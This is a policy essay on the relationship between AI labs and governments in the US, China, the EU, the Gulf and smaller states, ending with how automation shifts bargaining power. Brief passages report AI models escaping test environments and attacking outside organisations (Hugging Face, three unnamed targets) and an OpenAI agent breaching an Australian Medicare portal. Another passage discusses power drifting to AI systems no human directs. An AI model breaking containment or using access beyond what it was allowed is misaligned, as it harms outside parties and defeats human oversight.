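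The industry may also have more influence than its losses suggest. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that the pro-industry groups aim partly to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague might quietly drop a bill, and election results wouldn't show it. Bores sees the opposite effect, saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

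Voters often could not tell that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA, President Trump's political movement, and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such help has no mandate from voters on AI, but probably knows who paid for the advertisements. The super PAC Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

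### The campaign to override state AI laws

Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that overrides, or *preempts*, state AI laws. The case for one is reasonable, because a model works the same way in Texas as in New York and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But Congress has passed no general AI law. If it blocked the states' rules without writing its own, very little regulation would remain.

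In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that was closer to a trade. It would override state laws on AI development for three years but require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little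 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The administration has looked for ways to override state AI laws without Congress. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move to override them since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can have federal lawyers challenge a state law in court, but that is slower and less certain than an act of Congress. Eighteen months after the House vote, the industry still had no general override, despite a sympathetic president and Republican majorities in both chambers throughout.

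### Rivalry with China as an argument for lighter rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that firms and politicians use competition with China to make regulation look unpatriotic. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. When every country acts on this belief, all of them become less safe, an outcome he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

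His best evidence is what the companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state-level rules could weaken the economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Anthropic warned that authoritarian regimes were "actively courting American AI companies", and that developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy.

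The argument is older than today's AI models. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy in 2018, his notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation assumes that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that rules slow it down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. He disputes all three. He notes that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead is short. Clear rules can help firms by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows, and a country that races without safeguards gives its enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

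But a company can profit from a true warning. China does have capable labs, and by jhallard's estimate the American lead was only about seven months in early 2026. Abiri's point about the shrinking gap supports both sides. It suggests that no country can keep a large lead for long, but also that a delay of a few months could decide who has the best model at a critical moment, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks one such moment could settle the contest.

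A firm's argument that regulation would help China is stronger against some rules than others. A licence that holds up every new model for six months could use up most of a seven-month lead. A duty to publish a safety plan would take a few employees' time, and a duty to protect model weights from theft would hurt China more than the lab. A firm that cites China against all three is probably thinking of its own convenience. The 2025 submissions were more mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to work more closely with the government on security, including a federal ability to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system", which would increase oversight of the labs themselves.

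The submissions also can't show whether the companies changed anyone's mind. Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it, may simply agree with them.

### Telling capture from agreement

Captured officials favour the firms they oversee because of what those firms give them or control, such as money, jobs or information. Officials who would have made the same choice without these things merely agree with the firms. Nobody can directly observe what officials would have chosen without them, but several kinds of evidence are relevant.

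Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's gifts to the incoming Trump administration, which began in late 2024, produced clear returns in policy. The gifts can hardly have caused Trump to revoke his predecessor's AI safety order in January 2025, because the Republican Party's platform had promised this in July 2024, before most of that money arrived. The gifts may still have influenced later decisions on permits, exports and state laws.

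The US government has also acted against AI firms, which a captured government would rarely do. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The Pentagon's blacklist and the June export order hit only Anthropic, so a sceptic could suspect that its rivals had won the government's favour. The commission's inquiry fits that suspicion less well because it also covers OpenAI, though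 it may not lead to a penalty.

Bills are weaker evidence, because a member of Congress can easily introduce one. In September 2026, Bullis counted dozens of proposals to regulate the industry or help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, but it shows that the industry's money has not kept radical proposals out of Congress.

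The dispute between Leading the Future and Public First also makes it less likely that the AI industry as a whole will capture lawmakers, because each group gives them reasons to doubt the other. But both groups draw on money made in AI, and people who want no frontier AI at all have no comparable funding. Stricter rules can also benefit a large lab, because it can afford audits that would bankrupt a small competitor. A firm's position on regulation therefore does not prove whether it is motivated by public spirit or greed.

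The strongest sign of capture would be a policy that helps a firm while defeating the officials' own stated purpose. If officials override state laws so that one national standard can protect the public, they need to write that standard. If the next Congress keeps both the override and the audits in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, it will have made an ordinary bargain with the industry. If it passes the override but drops the audits after a round of donations, without new evidence that the audits cost too much, capture will be the better explanation.

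## How the relationship differs in China, Europe and the Gulf

American AI firms seek the favor of officials whose power over them has legal limits. China's party-state faces far fewer limits, and it directs private firms without owning them. The European Union can fine foreign labs or shut them out of its market, but it has few labs of its own. The Gulf monarchies use their money, energy and land to gain a stake in American AI.

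### How China directs firms it does not own

A Chinese AI company has to satisfy the government before the public can use its model. Since August 2023, any company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. Some permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

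The Communist Party also operates inside firms. Its constitution requires a party branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. The branch rarely runs a private business, but officials can use it to learn what is happening there and to reach managers directly.

Where officials want a formal say, a state fund can buy a tiny stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The board seat matters more than the profits from such a small stake. By contrast, the stake that OpenAI discussed with the US government was worth tens of billions of dollars but might have carried no votes.

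The state also pays for much of what the firms need. The Cairo Review reports that officials are pressing the large state-owned companies to build more computing centres, and that the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease compute. But Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, so a lab that relies on subsidised compute may have to accept slower hardware.

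### Ant Group and the crackdown that followed

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, a payments and lending company, was preparing to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It would have been the largest flotation up to then, and it valued Ant at more than $300 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were stifling innovation. Officials summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

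The regulators had a serious case. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. But officials had known this for some time and still approved the flotation. The timing suggests that Ma's speech also mattered.

Ant had to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10% of Ant's consumer-lending business. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July, regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than in 2020. The owners lost more than 200 times as much from the fall in value as from the fine, though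 part of the fall reflected a general slump in Chinese technology shares.

The authorities then turned to other companies. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market power. In July they began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing, which it later had to give up. That month they also banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. By February 2025 President Xi Jinping was courting private business again, at a meeting that Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended.

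When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company sued within days and won one of its two cases. Ant Group, by contrast, complied with every demand from Chinese regulators. Chinese founders know what happened to Jack Ma, Ant's founder, so officials can often get companies to comply just by hinting at what they want.

### Manus and the limits on travel

Manus makes AI agents, programs that independently carry out tasks such as web research. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until 2025. That year it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed the Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

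In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta, on national security grounds, to undo its purchase of Manus. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026), and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. By September the founders were in charge again. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions talk that the Chinese technology company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

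China thus forced Meta, an American company, to give up Manus, a Singaporean one. It could probably do so because both companies had a lot to lose in China. Manus's founders are Chinese, and Chinese businesses spent about $18 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, about nine times the price of Manus, even though China blocks Meta's platforms.

Blocking a sale achieves little if the engineers can leave. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. By late September, officials had told some executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) attributes this information to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same report, adds that the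 restrictions are not a total ban and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of all affected staff.

China's new border rules, which took effect on 15 September, let officials stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration says the rules do not target ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese official argued that the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

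Seizing an American lab would have serious drawbacks, largely because its researchers could quit and go elsewhere. Travel limits reduce this problem for Beijing, since a researcher who resigns still can't take the knowledge abroad. But the limits can't make researchers work well, and they may backfire by giving ambitious young researchers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

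### What heavy control costs, and when Beijing might take over a lab

The Cairo Review essay calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and considers over-steering its main danger. China's best labs need elite engineers, contact with foreign researchers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A lab that answered mainly to officials could lose its best people and slow down, even with privileged access to state compute. As evidence that Beijing knows this, the essay cites official plans that repeatedly promise better pay for talent and support for private firms, and a 2025 law that reaffirmed the private sector's place in the economy.

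Close state supervision evidently doesn't prevent excellent research, since DeepSeek became world-famous four years after the crackdown on Ant. Chinese labs still trail the best American ones by some months, but American chip controls explain at least part of that gap, and nobody has separated their effect from that of supervision.

Because Beijing can already steer its labs, it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review expects it to consider harder measures in five situations:

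- A lab becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or social matters.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities.
- Leading labs slip out of the state's control by using foreign capital or computing centres abroad.

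Even then, the essay predicts tighter licences, compulsory government access and closer ties to state companies before any formal takeover. Manus fits this prediction. It had taken foreign capital and moved abroad, and Beijing responded by reversing a sale without taking over the company. But Manus builds products mainly on other companies' models, so its case is weaker evidence of how officials would treat DeepSeek if it defied them.

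China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 the planning agency that had blocked the Manus deal said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A law could make official demands on firms more predictable, but it would do less to limit them, because Chinese courts do not overrule the party.

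### Do Chinese labs work for the military?

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. However, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that although state-owned defence groups and institutes led, newer private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu disputed.

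DeepSeek's models have reached China's armed forces. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military procurement notices that year had mentioned them, and that the state arms maker Norinco had displayed a military vehicle that used them. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek helped, because the company publishes its model weights and a military contractor can download and adapt a model without asking it.

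The essay may therefore be right about the labs but still understate the military's use of their work. A lab that publishes its models' weights also gives up the kind of veto over military use that Anthropic tried to keep, whatever the lab's founders think about autonomous weapons.

### Europe's new powers over foreign models

The European Union has about 450 million consumers and very few frontier labs. Investors valued Mistral of France, the best known of these labs, at €11.7 billion in September 2025, less than 1% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. European officials therefore influence AI mostly through the rules they set for companies based elsewhere.

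The AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All makers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that makers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

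The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order its maker to correct a problem and have the model withdrawn from the market. 高 (2026) traces these powers through the Act in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine for a model maker is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Anthropic could afford that, so the power to withdraw a model is the greater threat.

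Using these powers requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 in July, about as many as its American counterpart (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National regulators are also behind. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

The first test came from two accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

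In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information, after deciding that what they had volunteered was not enough. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. The requests also covered outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

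The companies have a plausible legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers doubt that the Act applies. The Commission could answer that the escapes show the companies failed to assess risks, as makers of advanced models must. The research exemption also makes most sense for tests that harm nobody outside the lab. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will be able to act on a model only once it is on sale, although a lab's most capable model is usually unreleased.

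### American trade pressure on Brussels

The Commission also has to consider how Washington will react. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He acted under Section 301 of a 1974 trade law, which lets the US government impose tariffs on countries it finds to be treating American commerce unfairly.

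American officials complain that these fines work like a tax on successful American companies. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. The Commission replies that it is punishing conduct, and its competition law also covers ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking. But few European companies are large enough for the law to cover, so American companies pay most of the fines.

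Tariffs are a powerful reply because they hit exporters who have nothing to do with technology. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), the trade specialist Yan Guangpu describes this as opening a second battlefield. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point on all of it would raise about €5.3 billion a year, six times the Google fine. American buyers would pay part of that, but European carmakers and winegrowers would still press Brussels to back down.

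The pressure has not stopped enforcement. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress were already calling for a trade investigation two days before the Google fine. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic three months after Trump's threat. Any effect is more likely to be lower fines or delayed rules. The Google fine was around 0.3% of its parent company's yearly revenue, while the law allows up to 10%, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the fine may have been proportionate, and European companies also wanted the delay.

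Trade threats also make it harder for European countries to tax what their residents spend on AI. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

An American lab can therefore be in conflict with its government at home but aligned with it abroad. If the European Commission fines Anthropic, for example, Trump would have to choose between defending a company his own administration has blacklisted and letting the EU punish an American firm.

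### The Gulf as investor, landlord and customer

The Gulf states can offer capital and electricity, which the labs need most. MGX, an investment firm Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026.

These minority stakes carry little formal authority, but they can still give investors influence. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators but argued that the company needed it to stay at the frontier. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give the funds soft power over the company. He was more worried about large data centres in the region, because they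 would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments.

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly 5% of what the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

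Washington attached conditions because the campus needs American chips. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to stop the chips from reaching other countries. G42 had already removed equipment made by China's Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. G42's share would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the campus's first gigawatt, at roughly two kilowatts per chip and its surrounding equipment. Washington can therefore approve the campus's chips in stages and stop if the Emirates break the terms.

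Gulf governments are customers too. Abu Dhabi plans to spend 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to make its administration run on AI by 2027. A state that is an investor, landlord and customer has several ways to reward or punish a lab. If the lab hoped to sell shares to the state the following year, the state would not need to make threats to get a model for surveillance.

Supporters of these deals argue that the Gulf would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that American operators and licences keep control in American hands. Critics answer that a host government could seize the servers, and any model weights on them, by force. Encryption would make stolen weights harder to use, and Washington could refuse to replace the chips, which go out of date within a few years. A seizure would make sense only if the host thought one generation of models was worth losing all the later ones. The host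 is unlikely to think so in ordinary times, but more likely to if a single model looked decisive.

### Directing, excluding and buying

| | Can it direct a lab? | Can it exclude a lab? | Main source of leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, any based in China | Yes, and it has its own models instead | Party, licences, compute, control of travel | Advanced chips and the risk of losing talent |
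| European Union | Only the few based there | Yes, but with few replacements | Access to a rich market | American tariffs, small staff |
| Gulf states | Their own firms, but not the American labs they invest in | Yes, but they want the opposite | Capital, energy and sites | American chip licences, exposure to attack |

A government gets the most bargaining power from being able to exclude a lab when it has a good alternative. China can do without OpenAI because it has DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the EU excluded the best American models, European businesses would have to use weaker models than their American competitors. Labs can also choose to stay out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a new family of models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

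### Countries that can only buy

Most countries have no frontier lab, no market as large as Europe's and no wealth fund like Abu Dhabi's. They also have little say in the rules. Chesterman notes that in 2024 the United Nations counted seven main international initiatives on AI and found that about a hundred countries belonged to none of them.

Australia is a rich American ally, but an incident in 2026 showed how exposed it is to American AI companies. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher AI rules (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Australia can require companies to report such breaches quickly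 and penalise those that don't. But the logs and the engineers who can explain them are mostly in the United States, so Australian investigators still need OpenAI's cooperation.

The US government can also cut foreign users off without consulting their governments, as it did with the export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A contract doesn't protect these users, because the supplier has to obey its own government first. Suppose a hospital group gains $10 million a year from the best American model and $8 million from a weaker one that it runs on its own machines, and that a sudden cut-off would cost it $20 million. It should choose the weaker model if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 10%. A government that runs its tax system or power grid on AI would lose far more, so it should worry about a much smaller chance.

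The obvious alternatives are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and the US government cannot switch off, and the best of these are Chinese. Chinese models were already popular before June. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, overtaking American developers, who had about 16%. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its model for South-East Asian languages.

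A country that downloads a Chinese model still depends on other countries. It needs chips to run the model, and the best chips are American designs subject to US export controls. The model may carry Chinese censorship, though skilled engineers can train much of it away. The weights also go out of date, and a Chinese company that publishes its models could stop at any time, by choice or on orders from Beijing. Singapore can keep the version of Qwen it has, but it depends on Alibaba for the next one, and on the Chinese officials who already decide whether Alibaba's engineers may travel.

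## How automation changes whom governments and firms depend on

China restricts its AI engineers' travel because it needs their work and they could take it elsewhere. Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and firms have always needed workers and customers. Being needed lets people bargain or refuse, and they lose some of that power when a machine can do the same job.

### What people can withhold

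| Who depends | On whom | What those people can withhold | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Soldiers and police | Obedience | Autonomous weapons, automated surveillance |
| Government | Officials | Cooperation and silence | AI agents that handle cases |
| Government | Taxpayers | Income and compliance | Taxes on AI profits |
| Firm | Workers | Labour and know-how | AI agents |
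| Firm | Customers | Spending | Sales to other firms and to governments |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces. These people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so a ruler can't do too much harm to the groups they come from. Automated forces would weaken that limit and would also let a much smaller group attempt a coup.

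Officials can resist by delaying, leaking or applying a harsh rule leniently. An AI agent does none of this unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Automation would therefore move much of the power to refuse from thousands of officials to a handful of labs. Anthropic used this power when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon had replacement suppliers within months, faster than any government could replace an army.

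Taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's tax revenue in 2022, and most of the rest came from people's wages and purchases. Suppose a state raises $100 billion, of which $12 billion comes from profits. If automation halves the other $88 billion and the state makes up the loss by taxing profits, profit taxes rise to $56 billion. If ten firms pay half of that, they provide 28% of the state's revenue. The state then has reason to shift some of its concern from its workers to those ten firms.

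Firms need customers as well as workers. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that household spending is about 70% of American GDP and that about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Workers who lose their wages buy less, which should give firms a reason to keep them employed. But no single firm can save its customers' incomes by keeping its own staff, and firms can also sell to each other. For example, an AI lab can buy chips from a chipmaker that uses the lab's models to design them.

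People may gain bargaining power before they lose it. If AI does 90% of a task, the few who can do the rest become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers' bargaining power will last.

### Three accounts of where this leads

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes its citizens or an "absent Leviathan" too weak to protect them. Technology has shifted this balance before. According to one study the paper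 cites, factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It makes monitoring cheap, so a state could enforce every law all the time. Bullock and colleagues cite Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this constantly, and the police mostly ignore it. But AI also helps private actors hide from the state, through complicated finances, false identities and the volume of activity that billions of AI agents could generate.

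The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) described a future in which the state becomes too weak. It predicted that a slow American government would lose tax revenue and hand many of its functions to private companies. Its main precedent was New York, where taxis fell from about 90% of rides to about 10% in five years as apps such as Uber replaced them. The city's 2018 cap on the number of ride-hailing cars weakens that precedent. The essay also predicted that the White House and Congress would be regulating frontier labs by around 2030. The White House started years earlier, but Congress has not yet done so.

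Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about what happens if institutions stop needing people. In their view, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because institutions can't function without them. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were dictatorships that needed educated workers, and both became democracies within two generations. If that need disappears, institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Power might pass to a small elite, or to AI systems that no human effectively directs.

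Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the state and the economy would correct each other. If AI replaces workers, a government can tax firms and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it for money, which would give officials leverage over them. Firms can also use their wealth to influence officials.

The third account compares income from AI with income from oil, and its supporters call the danger the *intelligence curse*. Governments build schools and firms train staff because productive people earn them money. If AI earned the money instead, this reason to invest in people would disappear. The account is narrower than Kulveit and colleagues' because it assumes that human rulers and owners stay in charge but lose interest in everyone else.

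These differences affect what a country should do. Strong encryption protects citizens from an overbearing state but makes a weak state weaker. Breaking up a dominant lab would reduce its power over the government but wouldn't restore the need for workers. Bullock and colleagues are the most hopeful of the three. They think that well-designed institutions could keep a country in the corridor, and that AI could even improve public services and give citizens a more direct say. But their framework groups citizens and powerful companies together as "society", which is a drawback when analysing the contest between governments and labs, because AI could strengthen a lab and weaken the public at the same time.

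Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, largely because pensioners vote. This is a good counterexample to the idea that governments neglect people they don't need. But votes protect people only while governments that lose elections give up power, and they do so partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help them stay. The pessimists' case is therefore much stronger if AI replaces the security forces than if it replaces only office workers.

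### What oil-rich states show

Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a government that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, which provides about 75% of the Saudi state's revenue. The usual theory is that such governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

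Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, attributes much of this to the stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and critical press that Norway had before it found oil. This should reassure other established democracies, but Norway is a mild test because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers, and because most Norwegians kept their jobs.

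Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Yet from 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to spend on the population. If they are right, the comparison with AI becomes more worrying, because automated surveillance and policing could remove that threat.

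Scholars also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juul Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised foreign oil companies and started to collect most of the income themselves. AI profits currently go to private firms, as most oil income did before nationalisation. A government that took over the labs, or half their shares, would gain an income that didn't depend on its voters' work.

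The comparison with oil is imperfect in other ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for when it does, while AI keeps improving. Oil also usually belongs to the country where it is found, whereas most countries have no frontier lab. They would lose wage taxes and receive little of the profit from AI to replace them.

### Whether officials can keep up with a lab

Automation also affects the balance between governments and labs, because a lab whose models speed up its own research may advance faster than officials can assess it. The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving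 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index combining many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

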